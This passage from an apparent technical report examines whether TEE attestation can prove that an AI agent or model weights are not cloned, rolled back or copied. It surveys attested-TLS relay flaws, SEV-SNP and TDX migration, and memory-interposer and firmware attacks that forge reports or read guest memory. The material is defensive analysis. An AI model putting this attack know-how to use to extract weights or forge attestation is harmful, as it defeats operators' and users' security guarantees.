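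Claim 3, that no second instance is live, has slightly stronger support because of the handover. Someone who started a second instance from the published software would get the right hash but not the passwords, which the first instance had already changed. However, a second instance made from saved state would also have the passwords, and the report cannot rule one out. The developers wrote that the agent ran on a single machine, but outsiders had no other evidence of this.

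Claim 4, that no usable copy exists elsewhere, is best supported for the passwords, but only for a week. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the credentials to a log so that the administrator could recover the account. The signature on the old report would still be valid after that. The claim never applied to the weights, because other companies hosted the model. Twitter and the email provider could presumably also have restored access themselves. Nous Research suggests that platforms could one day run part of their login systems in attested hardware.

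Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the project's list of three limitations: the agent needs Intel TDX hardware, has a single point of failure, and relies on OpenRouter. Snapshots, rollback and second instances do not appear in that list or in the launch post.

### After loading

Most of what tee_hee_he's report did not prove follows from what attestation measures and when. NVIDIA describes its attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved software, the start-up measurements stay the same. NVIDIA lists such bugs among the risks its design does not cover. An AI agent's behavior can also change without any bug, because it is influenced by text the agent reads, which nobody has hashed in advance.

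Limits on use have the same gap. Das observes that attestation happens when a session or workload starts and does not cover each later release of sensitive information, such as a model's internal activations. If the count of past releases is kept in ordinary memory, an operator can reset it, just as they can reset the count of password guesses.

Repeating the attestation at intervals would reveal that a machine had restarted with different software, but not that it had been cloned, so two consecutive valid reports may come from different instances.

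### Which machine is at the other end

A client usually receives the report over a network that the operator controls, so it must also check that the report describes the machine it is talking to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid server identity and a valid report are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints.

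The usual approach is attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the client chooses a secret number x, the server chooses y, and they exchange gˣ and gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and derive their encryption keys from it. The server also signs the exchange with a private key to rule out an impostor in the middle. In Cocos AI's version, the report arrives during the handshake and contains a hash of the matching public key, which is why d above included that key.

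Relaying the encrypted traffic does no harm because, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains, the keys and the readable text stay inside the attested virtual machine. Problems arise if the encrypted connection ends outside that machine.

One way is diversion, in which the attacker connects the client to a different server that can also produce a valid report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found such attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft IETF protocol. Both protocols send the report in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns that the server has genuine hardware and the right software, but not whose server it is. The other server may be in the same data center or a different one, as Sardar (2025) noted in a talk to an IETF group. A clone is an ideal target for diversion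 because it runs the same software as the original. The client would not notice that the clone was in another building, because standard reports don't include a machine's physical location, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine machine's report as their own and reads the traffic. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of binding the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The report's guest-chosen field contained one of these:

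- the random number that the client sends in every TLS handshake
- a separate nonce for the attestation
- the "early exporter", which in an ordinary connection depends only on the client's opening message
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key (Cocos AI's method)
- the attestation nonce with both

None of the seven prevented relaying, because they all lack a secret that only the client and the genuine server share. If a design relies on a nonce alone, an attacker can attach the genuine report to a connection that uses the attacker's own key. Adding the server's public key blocks this, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) counts designs that bind the server's certificate as robust. But the ProVerif analysis also assumes that the attacker has obtained the server's temporary private key. The attacker can then complete the handshake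 in the server's place, and the nonce, the public key and the report all pass the client's checks.

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for the Cocos AI flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), makes the same assumption explicit. An attacker must first extract the temporary key, through physical access to the server or attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on Intel and AMD hardware, and no patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

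How serious this flaw is depends mostly on whether the key can leave the TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from another vendor, attributes the flaw to one way of constructing the protocol, not to the hardware or attestation itself. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while well-known hardware attacks have lower scores or none. The comparison is shaky, since some of the physical attacks on their list lack a score only because nobody assigned them an entry in the vulnerability catalogue.

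The vendors' defence is reasonable for a customer worried about a thief on the network, and weaker here, where the suspect owns the server and can open it. Extraction may not even be necessary. Sardar and colleagues add that a random number generator in a cloned or rolled-back state can produce the same "temporary" key again. A report that names the key would then fit more than one instance. (An operator who can forge the report itself does not need to relay one. The attack TEE.fail produced a TDX report that verified at Intel's highest trust level, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts.)

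The analysis also prompted a search for ordinary programming errors. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed that its client could accept AMD reports in which the guest-chosen field was empty or missing, in which case neither the nonce nor the public key protects anything.

Vendors have responded in different ways. Cocos AI plans to use the server's signature to tie the report to the handshake's encryption keys, a fix the researchers proposed. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), written for Google Cloud, instead proposes protecting the private key with SVSM, a small trusted layer inside AMD confidential virtual machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its sample implementation in July, and the company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, the researchers assessed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI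 service as still vulnerable. Miladinovic and colleagues report that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system but had not found the relay attack or used formal methods.

The researchers' paper is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, but the IETF has set up a working group for the problem. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires a protocol that binds the evidence to the TLS connection and allows fresh evidence for each connection, with formal analysis alongside the design work. One proposal before the group, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), sends the report after the handshake, when the two sides share secret keys that the report can be tied to.

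When attestation follows the handshake, the connection is already open before the check begins. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the first data would flow before attestation finishes, so a client has to hold back anything secret until then. Attestation can show the client that its connection ends in an attested instance, but not whether that instance is the original or a clone.

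## How confidential virtual machines block snapshots and migration

Attestation cannot detect a clone, so a verifier needs to know whether the operator can make one. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP prevent the hypervisor from taking a usable snapshot on its own. Both allow migration under certain conditions, and a verifier can learn much about those conditions from the attestation report.

### Memory keys and page ownership

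SEV-SNP relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor on the same chip as the main ones. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the firmware that runs on it. When the hypervisor creates a protected virtual machine, the firmware generates a random memory key and installs it in the memory controller, the circuit that passes data between the processor and the memory modules. The controller uses this key, which the hypervisor never has, to encrypt what the guest writes to its private memory and decrypt it when the guest reads it.

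Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting a guest's page with older ciphertext. SEV-SNP therefore also keeps a table that records, for each page of physical memory, which guest owns it, the address at which that guest sees it, and whether the guest has accepted it. The hypervisor can hand out free pages and take pages back, but it cannot write to a page while a guest owns it. Taking a page back also cancels the guest's acceptance, which the hypervisor cannot restore by itself.

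Intel's TDX gets a similar result without a separate processor. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) describes how TDX adds a processor mode for a trusted Intel program, the TDX module. The hypervisor must go through this module to manage a protected machine, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD). Each TD has its own memory encryption key.

### What an operator can do with a saved copy

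Suppose the hypervisor copies every encrypted page of a SEV-SNP guest to disk. (Some AMD processors can prevent even this. With an option called ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor reads constant values instead of the encrypted data.) The outcome depends on where and when the operator tries to load the copy:

- **On another machine**, the memory controller has a different key and decrypts the pages to noise. Even an authorized migration leaves the original memory key behind.
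- **On the same machine, after the guest has stopped**, the result is also noise, because the firmware generates a new memory key for each new guest. The firmware keeps a guest's other keys and settings in an encrypted "context page", which becomes unusable when the hypervisor shuts the guest down.
- **On the same machine, while the guest is running**, the key is still the right one, but the hypervisor cannot write to the guest's pages. It can take a page away and return it with the old contents, but the guest then gets an error when it uses the page. A correctly written guest does not accept the page again.

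The operator could also use the saved pages as the starting contents of a new guest. The firmware would encrypt them again and normally include them in the measurement, so the new guest would contain unreadable data and have the wrong hash.

A hypervisor still needs to move pages out of memory when memory runs short. It has to do this through the firmware, which decrypts the page and encrypts it again under a second key, the "offline" key. The firmware also computes an authentication tag, a short value derived from the key and the page's contents, so that any change to the page can be detected. The hypervisor can store the encrypted page anywhere, but the firmware stores the tag in a page that only it can write to. If that page also has to be moved out, the firmware stores its tag in another such page, and so on up to a last entry in the guest's context page.

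When restoring a page, the firmware checks the tag and then marks the entry as used, so the hypervisor cannot load the same saved page twice or substitute an older version. The hypervisor can move the whole guest to disk and back, but this is only a long pause because the guest continues from where it stopped.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory can have three guarantees. Confidentiality means someone who obtains the stored data cannot decipher it. Integrity means a read from an address returns a value the processor once wrote there. Freshness means the read returns the latest value the processor wrote there.

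The difference between integrity and freshness matters when an attacker can access the memory modules directly. Suppose the processor stores a ciphertext c₁ at address a with the tag t₁ = MAC(a, c₁), where computing MAC requires a secret key, and later replaces them with c₂ and t₂. An attacker who puts back both c₁ and t₁ passes the integrity check, because the processor computed t₁ for that ciphertext and address. Including a counter n in the tag, t = MAC(a, n, c), helps only if the processor knows the current n. There are too many counters to keep on the chip, and an attacker can restore old counters stored in memory along with the old data.

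A hash tree solves this problem with very little storage on the chip. For four blocks of data d₁ to d₄, let hᵢ = H(dᵢ), where H is a hash function, and compute

R = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

The processor keeps only R on the chip and leaves the other hashes in ordinary memory. To check d₂, it hashes the block, reads h₁ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄) from memory, computes the root again, and compares it with R. An attacker can restore an old d₂ together with every old hash in memory, but the result will not match the new R. The drawback is that the processor must update every hash from a block up to R whenever that block changes.

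The first SGX processors used a tree of this kind, with counters and tags in place of plain hashes. They had 96 MB for protected data, in blocks of 64 bytes. That makes 1,572,864 blocks, each with a counter. The processor grouped the counters by eight, gave each group a counter of its own, and repeated this until few enough remained to fit on the chip:

1,572,864 / 8⁴ = 384.

A read could therefore involve four levels of counters in memory. With the same block and group sizes, a terabyte of memory has 2³⁴ blocks and needs nine levels to get below 384 counters. If each counter and each tag takes 8 bytes, together they would add more than a quarter to the memory needed. Even the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes 140 GB, which is over a thousand times the original 96 MB.

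Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers in 2021, and the designs for whole virtual machines do not have one for running memory either.

| Memory | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX processors | Encryption | Tags | Tree of counters |
| SGX on large servers | Encryption | Against software only | Against software only |
| Intel TDX | Encryption | Against software; an optional 28-bit tag per block also detects most physical changes | Against software only |
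| AMD SEV-SNP | Encryption | Against software only | Against software only |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU, confidential mode | Access control, without encryption | Access control | Access control |

"Against software only" means that the hypervisor cannot write old data back, but the processor would not detect someone doing so physically. Misono and colleagues list rollback of memory modules among the physical attacks outside the threat model for confidential virtual machines. An operator can exploit this gap with an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module, as researchers have done. SEV-SNP pages that the firmware has moved out of memory are better protected than those in use, because the chain of tags also ensures their freshness.

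### SEV-SNP's migration agent

Cloud companies need to migrate protected machines too. In SEV-SNP, a migration agent decides when this may happen. The agent is itself a small protected virtual machine, and the hypervisor binds it to the guest at launch. One agent can serve many guests, but a guest can have only one agent. A migration without the guest's help goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor asks the firmware to move all the guest's pages out of memory. The last tag goes into the guest's context page.
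2. The hypervisor asks the agent to export the guest. The firmware checks that this is the agent bound to the guest, sends it the guest's context over an encrypted channel, and makes the guest unable to run on the old machine.
3. The agent sends the context to a trusted place, typically another agent on the new machine.
4. The agent there imports the context. The firmware on the new machine has already generated a new memory key and now gives the guest a new identifier for its attestation reports.
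5. The hypervisor brings the pages back into memory and starts the guest.

This is stricter than ordinary live migration, where nothing forces the old machine to discard its copy. But the context that the agent receives includes the offline key and the last tag, which is everything needed to restore the saved pages. AMD's specification does not cover how the agent transfers and secures the context, and none of the firmware's listed import checks detects whether the same context has been imported before. A dishonest agent could therefore clone the guest by importing the context on two machines, or roll it back by keeping the context and importing it again later. The two clones would also start with the same offline key and nonce counter, which would expose them to the encryption failure described earlier for repeated random numbers.

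A faster form of migration uses the guest's own software. A part of the guest that the firmware measured separately at launch starts first on the new machine and receives the memory contents from the old one. To allow this, the firmware lets the old guest keep running after the export. AMD expects the guest's migration software to make the old guest unable to run once the transfer is complete, so the rule against two live copies depends on software inside the guest during such a migration.

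*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) uses a mathematical model of the firmware's interface to identify a further weakness. The analysis covers attestation, page swapping and live migration, and traces the weakness to messages between a guest and the firmware that are not tied to a particular platform. The paper shows several ways to exploit this, one of which undermines the integrity of attestation reports. It also proposes small changes that would let an outsider detect that a guest had moved to a vulnerable machine. Such a move matters to a verifier even when no copy stays behind, because the guest's secrets are then only as safe as that machine.

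### TDX's migration service

In TDX, a Migration TD takes the agent's role. Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2023) treats it as an extension of the trusted software of the TD it serves. *TDX Live Migration*, a set of independent notes on Intel's design, describes the procedure. The Migration TDs on the two machines first check each other's attestation evidence against a migration policy, which specifies the acceptable TD settings and software versions. They then exchange session keys generated by the TDX modules. The module on the old machine uses one of these keys to encrypt the TD's memory and other state, adding tags that reveal changes, and the untrusted hypervisors transfer the encrypted bundles to the new machine.

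Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026) lists separate operations to pause, export, import, commit and abort, and an "abort token". The token is needed because both machines hold a complete copy of the TD at one point in the migration. Once the old machine has handed over the right to run the TD, it may resume it only if the new machine has issued a token confirming that it has abandoned the migration. The hypervisor cannot forge the token, because the session key protects it.

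This rule helps prevent cloning by migration, but only if the Migration TD handles the keys correctly. If it installed the same session key in two destination TDs, the operator could try to load the same bundles into both. Intel also designed the feature for "cold" as well as live migration, and according to the independent notes, the operations can technically run on a single machine. Exporting a TD to storage and importing it later on the same machine is close to an ordinary snapshot and restore. A verifier should therefore assume that a migratable TD's running state can leave the processor, even if the operator has only one server.

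### Reading the settings in a report

The operator chooses a virtual machine's migration and debug settings at launch but cannot hide them, because the signed report includes them. On SEV-SNP, each setting is a single bit in the machine's guest policy. Nobody can change this policy during the machine's lifetime, and it moves with the machine during migration.

| What the verifier checks | SEV-SNP | TDX |
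|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Policy bit 19 | Attribute bit 0 |
| Migration | Policy bit 18 | Attribute bit 29 |
| Who can carry it out | Report identifier of the migration agent | Hash covering the service TDs bound to this one |

For example, bits 19 to 16 of a SEV-SNP policy might be 0011. The first 0 forbids debugging, and the second forbids a migration agent. The third bit is always 1, and the last permits an ordinary performance feature. Changing the bits to 0111 would allow a migration agent, and 1011 would allow debugging.

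A verifier should reject any machine with debugging on. The hypervisor can then ask the AMD firmware to decrypt the guest's memory page by page, which gives the operator a readable snapshot. On TDX, according to *Intel TDX Module ABI*, another set of independent notes, the debug setting opens both the TD's memory and its processor state to the hypervisor. The same notes add that Intel forbids a TD to be both migratable and debuggable. (A TDX guest running Linux prints its settings to its own log at start-up, as Li, in *x86/tdx*, a kernel patch from 2026, explains. An outsider needs the signed report instead.)

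If the attestation report shows that migration is allowed, the verifier also has to check the software that can perform it. AMD advises third parties to verify the migration agent's own report along with the guest's. They can then compare the agent's measurement with published code and check that the code never imports a guest twice. The agent cannot have a migration agent of its own, so there is no further agent to verify.

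On SEV-SNP, a zero in bit 18 rules out export by an agent, but the verifier has to read the guest's code to rule out export by the guest itself. According to one part of AMD's specification, a guest without an agent may not be exported and can migrate only by shutting itself down. But the detailed rules for the export command let such a guest export itself if the request comes from its most privileged software.

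A verifier can also detect a migration by comparing a new report with an earlier one, because the firmware generates a new report identifier when an agent imports a guest. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, assigns this identifier to one launched machine and the chip's identifier to a group of them, since many virtual machines can share a chip. Comparing reports does not reveal a clone that sends none.

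### GPU memory

In confidential mode, the H100 GPU blocks the host from reading or writing the protected part of the GPU's memory. The processor's memory encryption does not extend to this memory, which is in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA does not encrypt it either.

The GPU checkpoints described earlier depend on NVIDIA's driver, which here runs inside the virtual machine. A checkpoint would first put the GPU's data in the virtual machine's protected memory, so an operator outside the virtual machine could not use this method without the cooperation of software running inside it.

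Authorized migration of the virtual machine does not by itself transfer the GPU's contents. Intel lists export functions for a TD's memory, its general state and the state of its virtual processors, but none for an attached GPU. The context that AMD's firmware exports has no field for a GPU either. After a move, software in the guest would have to attest the new GPU, set up a new encrypted session and load the model again. This makes it harder to copy a session quickly and in full, but it does not prevent someone from rebuilding a copy from the weights and the text.

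### Software inside the machine, and its disks

Even if the hardware works perfectly and the report shows that debugging and migration are disabled, the software inside the machine can read all of its own memory and send it out, for example by writing full conversations to a log that the operator can read. The verifier therefore has to know what the measured software does, as well as whether the operator has changed it. This is a lot to check, because the trusted software of a confidential virtual machine includes a full operating system and typically runs to millions of lines of code, as Misono and colleagues note. Of the catalogued vulnerabilities they examined for SEV-SNP and TDX, 54% were in the underlying firmware, which the guest's developer cannot fix.

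Everything the guest sends to a network or disk also leaves protected memory. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP explains that this traffic passes through shared, unencrypted pages and recommends that software encrypt it, for example with HTTPS. A guest can also encrypt its disk with a key that it keeps in protected memory or obtains again after each restart.

Who else can open the disk depends on where the disk's key comes from. The SEV-SNP firmware can derive a key from a secret in the chip, so that a copy of the disk can't be opened on another machine. It can also derive one from a root key that moves with the guest, which the migration agent may supply. Neither method uses the guest's report identifier, so a second guest launched on the same chip with the same software and settings can get the same chip-based key and open a copy of the disk, much as a second SGX program can open a sealed file.

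The operator can also roll back an encrypted disk by replacing it with last week's copy before the guest restarts. The guest will decrypt the old copy without an error.

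## Attacks that bring back old memory or forge reports

TDX and SEV-SNP keep an operator from taking a usable snapshot only if the hardware works as designed. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to make it malfunction, some with a cheap circuit board and others through software.

An attack that reads a guest's memory gives the operator a copy, while the original's attestation report stays correct. A forged report gives the verifier the expected hash even though the machine is running other software, or the right software without protection. Forgery can hide a copy, and it can also produce one, because an operator with a forged report may be able to get the key to a model's weights from a key broker without breaking into a running instance.

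### Boards on the memory bus

Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all use an interposer, a board placed between the processor and a memory module. The operator must have physical access to install the board and must control the host's software to use it.

| | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Cost | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
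| Effect of the board | Two addresses lead to the same memory cell | Records traffic | Writes disappear |
| Affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX on large servers, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Reads protected data | Yes, on SGX | Yes, including signing keys | Yes, on TDX in its default mode |
| Forges a report | Yes, on SEV-SNP | Yes, on SGX and TDX | Yes, on TDX |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a board that makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The operator can use the unprotected address to save encrypted data and put it back later. Servers check for duplicate addresses at startup, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the board creates them only after those checks have ended. The researchers could read and change the memory of SGX programs, and they falsified attestation on SEV-SNP. Putting old ciphertext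 back rolls back part of the memory, so the attack undermines claim 2 (the system continues from its latest state) as well as claim 1 (the stated software runs on genuine hardware). Intel considers the attack outside the scope of its memory encryption and does not plan to list it in the public vulnerability catalogue.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so the ciphertext c = E(k, a, m) depends only on the key k, the address a and the data m. If a program writes 0 or 1 to the same address depending on a secret, someone watching the bus sees one of two ciphertexts and can tell when the value changes, without decrypting either. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such repetitions to work out an Intel attestation key while the machine signed a single report. Earlier work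 had put the cost of watching the memory bus at around $170,000, but they used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from a SEV-SNP guest on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where ciphertext hiding does not stop a device attached to the memory bus. These were keys for ECDSA, the signature method that Ethereum wallets also use, so an agent could lose sole control of a wallet even if nobody copies the rest of its memory. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

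### What DDRop did to TDX and SEV-SNP

DDRop uses an interposer to make the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the next read returns the old data without an error. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus down, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) price it at $159 in *DDRop*, based on a batch of ten and excluding research and assembly.

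In principle, a dropped write to a counter of password guesses would leave the old count in place while the rest of the system moved on. For TDX, the researchers chose a more valuable target, the page tables, which determine where in physical memory a guest's addresses lead. By dropping writes to these tables, they gave a guest of their own access to any physical address. What they could do with that access depended on how the machine checked memory integrity:

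| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another guest's memory or settings | Yes | No |
| Turn on debugging in another guest and read its memory | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own guest | Yes | Yes |

The debug attack corrupts the victim's settings. The attacker's guest has a different memory key, so whatever it writes there decrypts to random bits, and the debug bit is 1 half the time. Over n independent attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or about 97% for five. The hypervisor can then get the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original settings afterwards. The victim keeps running and its later reports correctly show debugging off, so a verifier who checks the debug setting will not notice that the operator has a readable snapshot.

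Cryptographic integrity stops this because the 28-bit tag on each block depends on the key. Data written under one guest's key has only about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check when the processor reads it under another's. But the attacker's own guest uses its own key, so its tags are correct. The researchers replaced that guest's launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and the TDX module then issued a valid report for a guest that could contain any backdoor. Cryptographic integrity therefore prevents an attacker from reading a running model this way, but it does not protect the weights if a key broker would release the key to the weights to the forged guest.

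De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, enough to undermine freshness, but they report forged attestation only for Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited, and adds that Intel and AMD both place the attack outside their threat models.

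### Attacks by an operator who controls the host's software

Several attacks on SEV-SNP need no interposer. Most of them target AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records which guest owns each page of memory. The RMP is in ordinary memory and its own entries protect it, so AMD's Secure Processor has to fill it in correctly when SEV-SNP starts. If the operator can interfere at that moment, the hypervisor may later be able to change the table and, with it, the guests' protection.

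*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) exploited a gap in this procedure. Schlüter (2026) lists faked attestation, debugging of production guests, and rollback of the saved state of a guest's virtual processor among the results. The rollback is direct evidence against claim 2 and required no hardware tampering. AMD has released fixes, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked the same table in a different way. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that sets up the machine before the operating system starts. The attack misdirects the Secure Processor's writes inside the chip, so the table keeps the contents the hypervisor gave it, yet SEV-SNP starts without an error. The researchers could then debug a guest while it ran and forge attestation reports. They tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and had no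 suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time without running any code in the victim, and that AMD has fixes for all three generations.

Mior and Skyfall became public in November 2026. The table compares them with Fabricked. None of the three attacks costs much for someone who already runs the server.

| | Fabricked | Mior | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|---|
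| Control needed | Hypervisor and BIOS | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Hypervisor |
| Reads a guest's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes a guest's memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forges a report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fix | Available for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | SEV firmware dated August 12; platform firmware planned for December | Microcode dated August 12; platform firmware planned for November |

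The researchers who developed Mior call it a software-only attack, although it uses a card that the attacker controls. An AI server will often contain a suitable card. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers sent the Secure Processor's writes to the card's memory, which left part of the real table uninitialized. They believe the processor reads the values back as a check, and the card could return them.

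In one test, the researchers turned on debugging in a guest that prohibited it, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest, whose reports then described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The researchers tested only one processor, again an EPYC 9135, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. The attack in *Mior* (2026) corrupts the chip's internal routing, as Fabricked does, but it exploits a different flaw, which has a separate fix.

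Skyfall can read data but cannot change it. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to data left in the processor's cache, which a hypervisor can sample through a known weakness in how AMD processors look up cached data. The researchers recovered a guest's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. Recovering the key was easier because they had modified the test guest to pause at the right moment, though they point to a known technique for stepping through an unmodified guest. A disk key is a small amount of data, but if the disk holds the model's weights, an operator who steals the key can copy the encrypted disk and decrypt it elsewhere while the guest's attestation report remains correct.

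StackWarp, from the CISPA research center in Germany, also needs only control of the host. It can redirect a program inside a SEV-SNP guest and recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. The researchers also suggest turning off hyperthreading, in which two programs share a processor core, for guests that need high integrity.

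*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor write values chosen by the attacker. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) read and changed memory inside a fully attested guest. Together with RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, these make five attacks from ETH Zurich on the same security processor and its surroundings in a little over a year, which is a reason for caution about any single patch.

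TDX has no comparable list, but this is only weak evidence that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel's equivalent of the mechanism behind Fabricked and gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD published much more for them to study.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

On Intel hardware, a chain of signatures connects each report to the manufacturer. Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key certifies an attestation key, which signs reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key from a computer that Intel's system listed as "UpToDate", meaning fully trusted. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE.

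The theft harms people who have never used that computer. A verifier usually checks that some genuine machine signed the report and that the hash is right, and a report signed with the stolen key passes both checks. The verifier is therefore relying on every machine it would accept. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that one machine in 10,000 has lost its key, independently of the others. If a verifier accepts reports from N machines, the probability that at least one of them has lost its key is

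1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ.

For N = 10,000 this is 63%, and for N = 100,000 it is over 99.99%. A verifier that accepts only eight specified machines has a risk of 0.08%, but the risk is higher if the suspect owns those machines, because the suspect would choose to attack them.

The problem extends to GPUs because NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, the TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek. An attacker who forges the processor's report does not have to run the software that should link it to the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own in an attack on dstack, a toolkit from Phala, the company whose framework ran tee_hee_he. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

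An attack on one machine can also expose a secret that many machines share. In the Secret blockchain network, every validator (a computer that checks transactions) stores the same master key in an SGX program. The researchers extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without Intel's signing key. Similarly, servers that run the same AI model all hold the same weights, so an attacker who breaks the protection of one server can copy the weights.

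### What revocation and updates can repair

To revoke a key, the manufacturer or the verifier adds it to a list of untrusted keys. This stops further forgeries with that key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. The victim machine's reports don't reveal a theft by TEE.fail, because the attack changes nothing in them. A central log might show one machine's certificate in more reports than one server could produce, but a careful operator would forge only a few. Revocation also cannot take back a model's weights, and it cuts off honest customers of the same machine.

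Fabricked and Mior make the Secure Processor sign a false measurement without extracting the chip's signing key, so they stop working once the flaw is fixed. A verifier can require the fixed version because an AMD report includes the versions of AMD's own firmware and microcode. AMD also derives the signing key partly from those versions, so old firmware should not be able to sign reports as a newer version. The rest of the BIOS cannot serve as evidence because the operator can replace it and the SEV-SNP report does not measure it.

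A version check doesn't show what an operator did before updating the firmware. An operator could copy a model in July, install the August firmware and pass every later check. In mid-November 2026, AMD had not yet given server makers the platform firmware, so a verifier that required the Mior fix would probably have rejected many servers. If it accepted older versions, it had to treat their reports as forgeable by the operator.

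No update can repair the weakness behind TEE.fail on existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode. Revoking a stolen key and issuing a new one would help only briefly if the operator can reattach the board and extract the new key.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, before any of these attacks. The encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no integrity or replay protection. Intel advises customers to understand the physical security of the machines they trust. Platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is shorter but has the same effect. Both companies treat the software attacks differently from the physical ones. AMD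 lists the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model, so it accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability and prepared a fix.

The researchers answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that others could get access through a technician who works on the racks, a board planted during delivery, or a government order. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors of server TEEs assume the operator will keep them physically secure, while many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

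Both sides largely describe the same facts. For a verifier who suspects the operator, the vendors' exclusion means that their products are not enough by themselves. A clear exclusion is at least more useful to that verifier than a vague promise, but marketing that describes protection from the cloud provider without mentioning the exclusion is misleading.

Cheaper equipment has also weakened a common defence of excluding physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues note that companies often dismissed such attacks as possible only in controlled laboratories with expensive equipment. Possible attackers now include hobbyists, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have published DDRop's board designs and firmware.

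### Proposed defences

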